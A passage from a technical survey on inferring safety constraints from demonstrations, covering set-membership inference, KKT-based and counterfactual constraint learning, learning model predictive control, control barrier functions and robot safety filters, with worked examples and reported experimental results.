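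Keeping the whole set can also give a narrower range than putting error bars around a single estimate. Taragna calibrates a position sensor whose error is at most half a millimetre. The error bars around the least-squares estimate of its sensitivity run from 516 to 588 volts per metre. The values consistent with the same measurements run from 541 to 558.

All of this depends on the error limit. If the engineer had trusted the voltmeter to 0.1 volts, no resistance would have fitted both readings, and the mistake would have been obvious. With a limit of 0.3 volts, the consistent values run from 9.9 to 9.95. If the resistance is really 9.8, the set excludes it and nothing in the data reveals the problem. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (2026) avoids a fixed limit on each error by bounding the errors' sample covariance.

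### Guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe and unsure

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, apply the same reasoning to constraints. The learner knows the general form of the constraint but not the numbers in it, which make up the parameter $\theta$. Let $\Theta$ contain every value that seems possible at the outset, and let $S_\theta$ be the set of points that the constraint permits if its parameter is $\theta$. The consistent parameters are those that permit everything the demonstrators did:

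$$\Theta_D=\{\theta\in\Theta:\ x\in S_\theta\ \text{ for every demonstrated point } x\}.$$

The guaranteed safe set contains the points that all of these parameters permit, and the guaranteed unsafe set contains the points that none of them permits:

$$G_{\text{safe}}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta_D}S_\theta,\qquad G_{\text{unsafe}}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta_D}S_\theta^{\,c}.$$

The learner is unsure about all other points and, if it is conservative, avoids them. The proof that this is safe is the same as for the resistor. If the demonstrations are safe and the assumed form is right, the true parameter is in $\Theta_D$, so the true constraint permits every point that all members of $\Theta_D$ permit.

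Suppose a road has a speed cap somewhere between 0 and 30 m/s, and three demonstrations reach top speeds of 12, 17 and 19 m/s. A cap below 19 would make the fastest demonstration unsafe, so the consistent caps run from 19 to 30, and the two slower demonstrations don't narrow that range. Speeds up to 19 are guaranteed safe because all of these caps permit them, and speeds above 30 are guaranteed unsafe because none do. The learner is unsure about speeds in between, which some of the caps permit and others forbid.

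Now suppose the driver who held 19 wanted to minimise travel time and could have gone faster. A cap of 25 no longer fits, because the driver would then have driven at 25. Only a cap of 19 remains. The learner now knows that every speed above 19 is forbidden, but the range of speeds it can use is the same as before.

If the unknown constraints can be arbitrary half-spaces, the same definitions yield the convex hull. A half-space $\{x: a^{\top}x\le b\}$ is consistent if it contains the feature expectations of every demonstration, and it then contains their whole hull. For each point outside the hull, the separating constraint described earlier is a consistent half-space that excludes it. The intersection of all consistent half-spaces is therefore the hull.

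Other assumptions about the form of the constraints give other guaranteed safe sets. The table applies four of these assumptions to the drivers at (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). The real rules in this example allow up to 0.35 of each feature.

| Assumed form of the constraints | Guaranteed safe set | Share of the permitted area |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of points | The three demonstrated points | 0% |
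| Arbitrary half-spaces | The triangle between them | 16% |
| Half-spaces with no negative weights | $x_1\le 0.3$, $x_2\le 0.3$, $x_1+x_2\le 0.4$ | 57% |
| A separate cap on each feature | $x_1\le 0.3$, $x_2\le 0.3$ | 73% |

Assuming separate caps works well here because the real rules are separate caps. If the real rule had been a joint budget of 0.4, a learner making this assumption would have permitted (0.3, 0.3), which exceeds that budget. The demonstrations are the same in all four rows, so any additional freedom comes from the assumption.

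There are usually infinitely many consistent parameters, so the learner does not list them. To check a point, it uses a solver to search for a consistent parameter that forbids the point. If there is none, the point is guaranteed safe. Similarly, the point is guaranteed unsafe if no consistent parameter permits it. Chou and colleagues also compute the largest cube around a point in which every point has the same status, which gives a motion planner whole regions to work with.

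### Why cheaper behaviour must be unsafe

Chou, Berenson and Ozay built a series of methods on the inference about the hurried driver. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, the learner is given the quantity each demonstrator was trying to minimise, how the system moves, the limits on its controls, and the start and goal of each task. If a demonstration achieves the lowest value of that quantity that is safely possible for its task, every trajectory that meets the known requirements with a lower value must violate the unknown constraint.

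The learner collects these lower-cost trajectories by hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one trajectory with a lower cost than the demonstration, picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set of lower-cost trajectories, and repeats. In the limit, the samples cover this set uniformly. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the set is an ellipsoid, and the sampler can find where the chosen direction meets its boundary by solving a quadratic equation. The sampling takes place on a computer, so no robot has to carry out an unsafe trajectory.

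Knowing that a trajectory of 20 states is unsafe is not very informative, since any of the 20 may be the cause. The method therefore also varies short stretches of a demonstration and keeps the rest fixed. If an unsafe trajectory differs from the demonstration in only one state, that state must be the unsafe one.

To combine the evidence, the learner divides the space into cells and solves an integer program. It sets $O(z)=1$ if cell $z$ is unsafe and $O(z)=0$ if it is safe, with two kinds of condition:

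$$\sum_{z\in\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\in\text{cheaper trajectory}}O(z)\ge 1.$$

Every demonstration must avoid all the unsafe cells, and every trajectory with a better objective value than a demonstration must pass through at least one. The learner tests a cell by marking it as safe and checking whether the program still has a solution. If it doesn't, the cell is guaranteed unsafe.

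Chou, Berenson and Ozay counted the possible unsafe sets in a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstrations, there were $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. After four demonstrations, 256 were consistent with the safe paths, but only 3 were also consistent with the lower-cost paths being unsafe. More demonstrations could not have separated these three, because no task has a lower-cost path that passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

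Another limit is that the learner can prove states unsafe only within $\Delta x$ of the unsafe set's boundary, where $\Delta x$ is the farthest the system can move in one step. A path that goes deeper passes through other unsafe states on the way, and these could explain the violation by themselves. This limit matters little for a conservative learner, which stays out of the interior anyway.

On a grid, the only cells guaranteed safe are those that a demonstration visited. In the 2019 method, Chou and colleagues replaced the grid with a parametric form, such as a box that the robot must avoid but whose corners are unknown, so evidence about forbidden points can enlarge the guaranteed safe set.

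For example, a robot might have to put cups on a one-metre shelf, part of which is off limits. A demonstrator who stands at the 50 cm mark and always uses the nearest permitted spot puts one cup at 30 cm and another at 70 cm. The spots between them are all nearer, so they must be off limits. If the off-limits part is a single unbroken stretch, it must be exactly this gap. The rest of the shelf is then safe, even where nobody has put a cup.

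Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to keep its gripper within unknown limits on position and tilt, as if carrying a full cup near a person. With seven optimal demonstrations, the method was right about every state it classed as guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe. In another test, a simulated arm pushed a block whose equations of motion the learner did not have, so the learner used a simulator to generate the trajectories that scored better than the demonstrations on the task's objective. Two demonstrations were enough to locate the forbidden box almost exactly. But the demonstrations in these tests were designed to be informative, and randomly chosen ones would probably do less well.

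### Optimality conditions

Sampling is difficult when the dynamics are complicated, and it assumes that each demonstration has the lowest cost of any safe trajectory. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) requires only that no small change to the demonstration could lower its cost without breaking a constraint. Such a demonstration satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard set of equations and inequalities for constrained optimisation.

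The speed cap shows how these conditions locate a constraint. A trip of length $D$ at constant speed $v$ takes time $D/v$, and the unknown cap requires $v\le\theta$. The KKT conditions give the cap a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, which measures how strongly it holds the driver back. Two of the conditions are

$$-\frac{D}{v^2}+\lambda=0,\qquad \lambda\,(v-\theta)=0.$$

The left-hand equation (stationarity) requires the constraint to cancel the driver's incentive to speed up. The right-hand one (complementary slackness) allows $\lambda$ to be nonzero only if the driver has reached the constraint. At $v=19$, the left-hand equation gives $\lambda=D/361$. This is positive, so $v-\theta$ must be zero and the cap is 19.

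The inference fails if 19 m/s is also the car's top speed. That known limit has its own multiplier $\mu$, and stationarity becomes $-D/v^2+\lambda+\mu=0$. The learner can now satisfy this condition with $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=D/v^2$, so every cap from 19 to 30 m/s is consistent again.

For a robot, the learner looks for constraint parameters and multipliers that satisfy the conditions at every step of every demonstration. If the forbidden region is a union of boxes, this search is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle at moderate sizes. The consistent set now contains the parameters for which such multipliers exist. It includes the true parameter, so the earlier proof of safety still applies.

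The learner need not know exactly what the demonstrators were minimising. It can treat the weights in their cost function as further unknowns and guarantee only what holds for all possible values of those weights. In one test, Chou and colleagues used a family of cost functions with 20 unknown weights. Every function in the family penalised long paths, and the learner still recovered the obstacle exactly. With a different family that had only two weights, it learned nothing. Those weights could be negative, so a preference for the longest path could explain the demonstrators' detours without any obstacle.

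Assuming only local optimality gives the learner less information. Suppose two demonstrated paths bend around a box. If the learner assumes each path is the shortest safe one, it can conclude that part of the box is forbidden. If it assumes only that they are locally optimal, an obstacle with no thickness could explain them. But the stronger assumption is dangerous if it is false. For example, a driver might go round the north side of a lake without knowing that the southern road is shorter. A learner that assumes the driver took the shortest allowed route will wrongly conclude that the southern road is forbidden.

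### When the form or the optimality assumption is wrong

The shelf example assumed a single off-limits stretch. If there is another from 80 to 90 cm, the learner will classify it as safe. A learner that allows for two stretches avoids this mistake, but it can guarantee safety only at the spots where the two cups stand, because the second stretch could be anywhere else.

Chou and colleagues proved the general version of this for forbidden regions made of several boxes. The learner's guarantees hold if it allows for at least as many boxes as there really are, although they may cover little, and they can fail if it allows for too few. A safe upper limit on the number can't be inferred from the demonstrations, because they may not reveal an obstacle that no demonstrator came near. Someone therefore has to provide the limit, which can be higher than the true number.

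When no limit on the number of boxes was available, the learner started with one and added another only when no constraint with the current number fit the demonstrations. On a U-shaped obstacle that takes three boxes to describe, it was still using two after the second demonstration and classed some safe states as guaranteed unsafe. The third demonstration forced it to add a box. This removed the errors but also some of the correct guarantees, because three boxes can fit the data in more ways than two.

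Suboptimal demonstrations cause a different problem, but the learner can allow for it given a bound on how suboptimal they are. Suppose the driver at 19 m/s takes at most 10% longer than the fastest legal time. The cap is then at most 1.1 × 19 = 20.9 m/s, so speeds above 20.9 are certainly forbidden, while those between 19 and 20.9 remain uncertain. In general, if a demonstration's cost is at most $1+\delta$ times the optimum, the learner can treat a trajectory as unsafe only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$.

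The effect of making this allowance too small depends on the form of the constraint. With a speed cap, the mistake is not dangerous. If the driver was dawdling and the real cap is 25 m/s, the learner wrongly treats 22 m/s as forbidden, but it was not going to drive at that speed anyway. On the shelf, the same kind of mistake is dangerous. Suppose the demonstrator just liked the spots at 30 and 70 cm, and the only forbidden stretch is from 80 to 90 cm. Because the learner assumes there is only one forbidden stretch, it will place that stretch between the two cups and treat 80 to 90 cm as safe.

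The KKT version has no guarantee for imperfect demonstrators, because we generally can't tell how far a trajectory that is 10% worse than optimal will violate the conditions. Chou and colleagues instead look for the constraint that minimizes the total violation. They tested this on a simulated robot bartender with 15 unknown constraint parameters, using five demonstrations a person recorded in virtual reality. They report that the resulting sets still tended to be conservative. Fitting the constraint took 17 seconds, and each query about whether a point or region was safe took 12 to 16 seconds, too slow for a planner that must check thousands of points while moving.

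### Policies that are provably unsafe

Using the convex hull requires no assumption that the demonstrators were optimal, but the learner cannot determine whether any policy outside it is safe. If the demonstrators were optimal, the learner can prove that some of these policies are unsafe. The provably unsafe policies form cones that point away from the hull in the feature space that Lindner and colleagues use.

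Let $v$ be the feature expectations of a demonstrator whose policy was the only best safe one for some reward, which may be unknown but must be a weighted sum of the features. Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be the feature expectations of the other demonstrations. Every policy in the following cone is unsafe:

$$\Big\{v+\sum_i\alpha_i(v-x_i):\ \alpha_i\ge 0,\ \text{not all zero}\Big\}.$$

With a single other demonstration $x_1$, the cone is the line from $x_1$ through $v$, continued beyond $v$. To see why it is unsafe, suppose some policy at a point $y$ in the cone were safe. Rearranging the formula gives

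$$v=\frac{y+\sum_i\alpha_i x_i}{1+\sum_i\alpha_i},$$

so $v$ would be a weighted average of points that are all safe. Its reward would be the same weighted average of their rewards, and at least one of them would then earn as much as $v$. This contradicts the assumption that $v$ was the only best safe choice.

Requiring a single best policy rules out a demonstrator whose reward is zero everywhere. The cones do not enlarge the inferred safe set, but they help decide which refusals are worth reconsidering, since there is no point in asking a supervisor about a policy that is certainly forbidden.

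Mistakenly declaring a cone unsafe is also fairly harmless. None of the three drivers in the earlier example was at a real limit, so none was optimal in the required sense. If the learner treats the driver at (0.3, 0.1) as optimal anyway, it will combine this point with the one at (0.1, 0.1) and mark (0.34, 0.1) as unsafe. That policy is actually safe, since the real limit is 0.35, but the hull already excluded it.

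### Choosing a single constraint

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually returns one constraint rather than all those that fit the demonstrations. A common approach is to assume that demonstrators are more likely to choose permitted behaviours with higher rewards, and then find the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely. Suppose fast driving has a high reward and the demonstrations reach top speeds of 12, 17 and 19 m/s. These speeds would be unlikely under a cap of 30 m/s, and lowering the cap makes them more likely. This approach would therefore choose a cap of 19 m/s, since any lower cap would make the fastest demonstration impossible.

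The preference for a minimal constraint makes a learner less cautious. Of the caps from 19 to 30, the least restrictive is 30, while a conservative learner acts as if the cap were 19. An algorithm that forbids only enough to make the data reasonably likely might settle on 21. This could well be closer to the real cap than 19 and would allow the learner to do more, but if the real cap is 20, the learner will break it.

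Chou, Berenson and Ozay faced the same choice in their grid method, where they could keep every consistent unsafe set or use the integer program to find the one with the smoothest outline. Choosing the smoothest recovered the true shape better in their experiments, but the result isn't guaranteed to be conservative. In the 2019 experiments, a neural network trained on the same safe and unsafe trajectories was usually less accurate than the set-membership method, and more demonstrations sometimes made it worse. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the network finding just one constraint that approximately fits.

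With a neural network, nobody has to specify the form of the constraint. Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, trains a network that assigns a number to each state and action, with positive values meaning forbidden. A separate network learns from the demonstrations how the system moves.

CF-KKT takes short windows from the demonstrations, 24 steps long by default, and randomly changes the actions. It predicts where each altered sequence would lead and adds up the predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward still available after the last step. If the total is higher than for the demonstrator's own actions, the method treats the sequence as a likely violation and trains the constraint network to give it a positive average value. A further training term, based on the KKT conditions, penalises the network for forbidding what the demonstrators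 did and for leaving their choices unexplained.

A more rewarding sequence must violate a constraint if the demonstrator was globally optimal and both the predicted motion and the estimate of later reward are exact. None of these conditions is likely to hold perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues compared the selected sequences with the hidden true constraints. On five simulated locomotion tasks, 92% to 100% of the selected sequences contained a violation.

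Both training terms were necessary. Trained with only the altered sequences, the network rejected every transition in a large set of test recordings. Trained with only the KKT term, it was too permissive on four of the five tasks. On one of these, it accepted 99% of the recorded transitions when only 77% were safe.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the learned forbidden region overlapped the true one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, while ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour, averaged 0.425. To make the scores comparable, the researchers classed the 15% of the maze with the highest values as forbidden for each method. The comparison therefore tests how well each method identifies the places most likely to be forbidden, but not where it would set the boundary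 on its own.

On the five locomotion tasks, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraint had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's. The largest reduction was on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, from 87.5 to 2.8 violating steps per 1,000-step episode. This is a considerable improvement for a method that learned the constraint without unsafe data. However, the policies were then trained partly on recordings that could contain violations, after the learned constraint had filtered them. On two tasks, the robots still broke the constraint in more than 50 steps per episode.

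CF-KKT is not guaranteed to be conservative, even though it accepted fewer of the test transitions than the true constraint would on all five tasks. On a hopping robot, it gave a randomly chosen unsafe state a higher value than a randomly chosen safe one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A boundary based on such values will almost certainly reject much safe behaviour and permit some unsafe behaviour.

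Zhang and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which the form of the constraint was known and only one number had to be estimated. In one version, called BlockedAnt, a four-legged robot had to stay at or above −3.0 along a line. (The BlockedAnt task among the five above limits joint speeds instead.) A KKT-based program, using a single demonstration, estimated the limit as −2.05, and a version of ICSDICE estimated it as −3.99.

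The two errors are almost the same size, 0.95 and 0.99, but they have opposite effects. A learner that estimates the limit as −2.05 will avoid the stretch between −3.0 and −2.05, which is safe. A learner that estimates it as −3.99 will treat the forbidden stretch between −3.99 and −3.0 as safe. The two estimates would score about equally well on mean squared error.

On another robot with the same limit of −3.0, ICSDICE was more cautious than the KKT program. It estimated −1.23, which excludes more than half of the permitted range below zero, while the KKT program estimated −2.98. The KKT estimates were cautious or exact on all four robots tested, probably because of how the program is constrained. It cannot place the limit where it would make the demonstration unsafe, and complementary slackness allows a limit to explain the demonstrator's behaviour only if the demonstrator reached it. An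 estimated limit that explains any of the behaviour should therefore coincide with the furthest point of the demonstration, which is also where a set-membership learner would place the limit.

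## Safe regions for systems that keep moving

A car driving at full speed towards a wall one metre away cannot avoid hitting it, even though it has not hit anything yet. A learner that judges each state by itself will miss this danger, because the current state breaks no rule and only later states do.

A simple model of braking shows the problem. Let $p$ be the car's position in metres relative to a stop line in front of the wall. Positions before the line are negative, so the only rule is $p\le 0$. Each second the car moves forward by its current speed $v$, and the driver can change the speed by at most 1 m/s:

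$$p_{t+1}=p_t+v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+u_t,\qquad -1\le u_t\le 1.$$

A car three metres before the line and moving at 2 m/s is in state (−3, 2). If it brakes, it passes through (−1, 1) and stops at (0, 0). However hard it brakes, a car at (−2, 2) reaches the line at 1 m/s or more and crosses it a second later. Suppose a learner assumes separate caps on position and speed, and its recordings show cars that stopped on the line and cars that reached 2 m/s. It will class (−2, 2) as guaranteed safe because that state is within both caps, even though the car can no longer avoid crossing the line.

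### Invariance

To rule out such states, control engineers look for a set that the system never has to leave. A set $C$ is control invariant if every state in it has an allowed action that leads to another state in it:

$$\text{for every } x\in C \text{ there is an allowed } u \text{ with } f(x,u)\in C,$$

where $f$ gives the next state. If $C$ also lies inside the permitted region, a controller that starts in $C$ and always picks such an action will never break a constraint. The largest set of this kind contains every state from which the system can obey the constraints for ever. It includes (−3, 2) but not (−2, 2).

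That largest set is difficult to find for nonlinear systems, but a recording of a safe run gives part of it. Suppose a car drove to the stop line without breaking the rule, and someone recorded its state and action every second. From any recorded state, repeating the recorded actions takes the car through the later recorded states to the line, where it can stay. The set of recorded states is therefore control invariant.

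This argument holds only if the run is complete. A recording that stopped at (−2, 2) would contain no violation, even though the system could no longer avoid one. The system must also respond to the same action in the same way each time.

### Improving on a safe recording

Repeating an old run is safe but doesn't improve performance. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) uses recorded runs to improve later ones. The method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again.

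Ordinary MPC can lead to a constraint violation just beyond the end of its plan. A car at (−4, 2) that plans two seconds ahead can keep its speed for one second and then brake, which takes it through (−2, 2) to (0, 1). The plan satisfies every constraint, but after the first step the car can no longer stop in time.

Rosolia and Borrelli prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a state from an earlier completed run. If $\ell$ is the cost of a step, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of stored states, and $Q(x)$ is the lowest recorded cost of getting from $x$ to the target, the controller solves

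$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+Q(x_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_N\in\mathcal{R},$$

with every state and action within the known limits. The controller learns the safe set $\mathcal{R}$, but someone has to supply the dynamics, the constraints and a first completed run. That run can be a poor one. Rosolia and Borrelli point out that a race car can always follow its track very slowly.

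In the braking example, suppose the first run starts at (−6, 0), drives at 1 m/s and takes seven seconds:

$$(-6,0),\ (-6,1),\ (-5,1),\ (-4,1),\ (-3,1),\ (-2,1),\ (-1,1),\ (0,0).$$

On the second run, the controller minimises travel time and plans three seconds ahead. Its best plan at the start speeds up to 2 m/s, slows down again and ends at (−3, 1), which was three seconds from the line on the first run, so the whole trip would take six seconds. One second later, the car is at (−6, 1) and the controller finds a faster plan through (−5, 2) and (−3, 2) to (−1, 1), which is one second from the line. The car arrives after five seconds, the shortest time possible.

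The second run adds two states to the safe set that the car had never been in before, (−5, 2) and (−3, 2). The car could enter them because the controller had the rule and had checked each step of the plan against it. A learner that had to infer the rules from the first run could not have done this, since nothing in that run shows that 2 m/s is permitted.

The controller always has a valid plan available. At the start of a run, it can use the opening steps of the previous run. If its current valid plan ends in a stored state, then after the first step the rest of the plan is still available, and the action recorded at that stored state extends it by one step to another stored state. The controller therefore has a valid plan at the next moment and at every later one.

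This fallback plan also explains why the cost does not rise from one run to the next. It costs no more than what is left of the old plan, so the cost already paid plus the cost still planned can only stay the same or fall. At the start of a run this sum is at most the cost of the previous run:

$$\text{cost of the new run}\ \le\ \text{cost planned at its start}\ \le\ \text{cost of the previous run}.$$

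In the example, these are five, six and seven seconds.

Rosolia and Borrelli tested the method on the same equations of motion, with limits on position and speed and a cost that penalised control effort and distance from the target. The supplied run had a cost of 57.196 and the next two had costs of 49.931 and 49.917, against an optimum of 49.916. They also simulated a car with nonlinear dynamics that had to drive around an obstacle. It took 39 time steps on the supplied run, then 21, 18, 17 and 16.

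### The hull of recorded states

Requiring the plan to end exactly on a stored state makes the optimisation slow, because the solver has to choose among separate points. For linear systems, Rosolia and Borrelli (2017), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, let the plan end anywhere in the convex hull of the stored states. Suppose the dynamics are $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$, and each stored state $x_i$ has a recorded action $u_i$ and a recorded successor $x_i^{+}$. From the average $\sum_i\lambda_i x_i$, the controller can apply the same average of the actions:

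$$A\sum_i\lambda_i x_i+B\sum_i\lambda_i u_i=\sum_i\lambda_i(Ax_i+Bu_i)=\sum_i\lambda_i x_i^{+}.$$

The next state is an average of stored states, so it is also in the hull. For example, the first car took action 0 at (−4, 1) and the second took action −1 at (−3, 2). The midpoint of these states is (−3.5, 1.5), and action −0.5 leads from there to (−2, 1), the midpoint of the two recorded next states.

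On the test problem above, this change cut the computing time from two hours to 40 seconds. From the same starting point, the controller settled after 44 runs when it planned two steps ahead and after 8 when it planned four steps ahead.

A learner can also use the hull without knowing the constraints. If the permitted states and the permitted actions each form a convex set, a controller that stays in the hull and averages the recorded actions obeys every limit at every step. This guarantee complements the one from the hull of feature expectations, which covers limits on expected totals. But the argument fails around obstacles like the tree in the earlier example.

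It also fails, in general, when the dynamics are nonlinear. Take a system with one state variable and

$$x_{t+1}=2-x_t^2+u_t,\qquad -0.5\le u_t\le 0.5.$$

With no control, a run that starts at −1 moves to 1 and stays there. The hull of its states is the interval from −1 to 1. From the midpoint, 0, the next state is between 1.5 and 2.5 whatever the controller does, so the system leaves the hull in one step. If the real limit is 1.2, it also violates the constraint.

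The exact condition appears in a later paper, *Minimum Time Learning Model Predictive Control* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019). For any collection of states and actions, each state in the hull must have an allowed action that leads into the hull of the successors. Linear systems with convex action limits and some nonlinear systems satisfy this condition. Rosolia and Borrelli had already used the hull in real time on a nonlinear racing problem, where it worked well but without a guarantee.

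Disturbances undermine even the linear guarantee. If the road is wet and the car at (−3, 2) slows only to 1.2 m/s, it will overshoot the line by 20 cm. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) extends the hull argument to this case, but requires each set that goes into the hull to be invariant under every disturbance considered. A few recordings can only approximate such a set, because each shows only one possible sequence of disturbances.

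### Barrier functions from demonstrations

For nonlinear systems, a control barrier function offers another way to fill the gaps between recorded states. This is a smooth function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a system that moves according to $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, every state in a region around the safe set must have an allowed action $u$ with

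$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. With $\alpha(h)=h$, $h$ can fall at a rate no greater than its current value, so its fall must slow as it nears zero and it never becomes negative. If a robot can set its speed directly and $h$ is its distance from a wall in metres, it may approach at up to 1 m/s from 1 m away, but only at up to 0.1 m/s from 0.1 m away. For the braking car, $h$ would have to depend on speed as well as distance.

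A barrier function also gives a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces any that violates the inequality with the closest action that satisfies it. Because the inequality is linear in $u$, finding this action is a small optimisation problem that can be solved quickly when the action limits are linear too.

The hard part is finding $h$. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learn it from recordings of safe behavior by a system whose equations of motion they know. They draw a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each demonstrated state and call the union of the balls $D$. They then sample points from a thin layer just outside $D$ and label them all unsafe. The system never has to visit these points, and many may be safe, but the labels force the learned safe set to stay inside $D$.

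The method then looks for the simplest function $h$ that satisfies three conditions, each with a positive margin $\gamma$:

- $h(x_i)\ge\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ at demonstrated states that are not too close to the layer.
- $h(x_j)\le-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ at the artificial points.
- $\nabla h(x_i)\cdot\big(f(x_i)+g(x_i)u_i\big)+\alpha\big(h(x_i)\big)\ge\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$ at every demonstrated state, where $u_i$ is the demonstrator's own action.

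The last condition uses the demonstrator's action as proof that a suitable action exists.

These conditions hold only at the sampled points, so the margins have to cover the space between them. Suppose $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant), and every point of the layer is within $\bar\epsilon$ of an artificial point. Then $h$ is at most $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}+L\bar\epsilon$ anywhere in the layer, which is negative if

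$$\bar\epsilon<\frac{\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}}{L}.$$

Similarly, a demonstrator's action still works at every state within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrated state if $\epsilon\le\gamma_{\text{dyn}}/L_q$, where $L_q$ is the Lipschitz constant of the left-hand side of the last condition.

Robey and colleagues checked these requirements on a two-dimensional problem. With $\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}=0.3$ and $\bar\epsilon=0.033$, $h$ could change by up to about 9 per unit of distance. The requirement on the dynamics was much tighter. With $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.017$, $L_q$ could be at most about 0.6.

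The real rule in this problem allowed every point with both coordinates at most 1. The demonstrations circled the origin, and the learned safe set was a ring around it, with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of about 0.4. The set left out the harmless area in the middle because the method had put artificial unsafe points there too. Robey and colleagues suggest omitting the unsafe labels from such a hole if every path from it to the real danger crosses the ring, because the controller can stop the system when it reaches the ring.

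Dense sampling becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. If each variable needs 20 sample values, two variables need 400 points and six need 64 million. Demonstrations help because they concentrate on the part of the state space that matters, but the guarantee then covers only that part. With a deep neural network, the Lipschitz constants are also hard to bound. For the gradient of $h$, the only general method Robey and colleagues knew of was sampling, which does not give a strict bound.

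The guarantee also requires $D$ to lie inside the true safe set, which cannot be verified from the recordings alone. If a driver passes 20 cm from a wall, that path is safe, but a ball of radius 30 cm around its nearest point to the wall includes part of the wall. So learning the safe set still requires someone to know roughly how close the demonstrators came to the real limits.

Careful demonstrators may not provide the most useful data. For example, a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane never shows how to get back to it. The inequality is easiest to satisfy where the recorded actions move away from danger, so Robey and colleagues recommend demonstrations of such actions.

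In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) drop the assumption that the learner knows the dynamics and the state exactly. It has a model of the dynamics and an estimate of the state, for instance from a camera, with a bound on the error in each. The method subtracts the worst effect of these errors from the left-hand side of the barrier inequality, so larger error bounds leave fewer acceptable actions. It also assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one state. A car's speed can't be determined from a single photograph, for example, so the learner would need a sequence of them.

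*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines the approach with constraint inference, and *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) uses barrier functions in imitation learning from observation.

### Safe sets for camera images

Checking whether the current state matches a stored one is of little use when states are camera images, because no two images are exactly alike. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation, and trains a classifier to decide whether a point in this latent space belongs to the safe set. As in learning MPC, the agent may explore only if it can return to states from which it is known to be able to complete the task. Wilcox and colleagues tested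 the method on four problems, including one in which a physical robot routed a cable.

The learned safe set here is not guaranteed to be conservative, because the classifier can accept an unsafe image as easily as reject a safe one, and compression may discard the detail that made the state dangerous. More recent work combines latent spaces with barrier functions. *How to train your latent control barrier function* (2026) covers smooth safety filters for constraints that are hard to model.

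### Filtering actions or training the policy

A designer can use a safe set to correct a policy's actions while the system runs, or to train the policy so that it needs less correction. Two studies of imitation learning show the drawbacks of each option. In both, the researchers supplied the safe set, so the results measure the effect of enforcing a limit but not the difficulty of inferring one.

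*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to policies learned from recordings. The policy proposes a sequence of actions. Before the robot carries out the next part of it, the filter checks that the robot will not collide with anything along the way, including between time steps, and that it can come to a safe stop afterwards. If either check fails, the robot follows the stopping manoeuvre that the filter approved in the previous round. The robot therefore always has a safe continuation, for the same reason that learning MPC always has a valid plan. The designers supplied the safety rules, the robot model and the planner for stopping manoeuvres, and the filter received the positions of the obstacles.

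In a simulated maze, the unfiltered policy always reached the goal, but only 15% of episodes were free of violations. The test was deliberately hard because the policy's training recordings included collisions. With the filter, 97% of episodes were both safe and successful, and they took about 11% more steps. The stopping planner alone had a safe success rate of 58%, because it could not plan far enough ahead to get through the maze. Steering the policy with a learned safety classifier, a softer form of constraint, raised the policy's safe success rate only from 15% to 18%.

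The gains were much smaller when a simulated robot arm had to pick a can out of clutter and put it in a bin. Jung and colleagues used 184 safe demonstrations to train a diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise, and ACT, which uses a transformer network. The filter raised the share of safe successes from 58% to 68% for the diffusion policy but lowered it from 62% to 58% for ACT. It eliminated collisions for both, though the diffusion policy took nearly twice as many steps.

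Although every demonstration was safe, both policies had learned to push the clutter aside. The filter blocked this, and a policy with no other way to reach the can would keep proposing it. In a further test with eight versions of each policy, those that replanned after fewer actions did better under the filter, possibly because they had more chances to propose an acceptable action.

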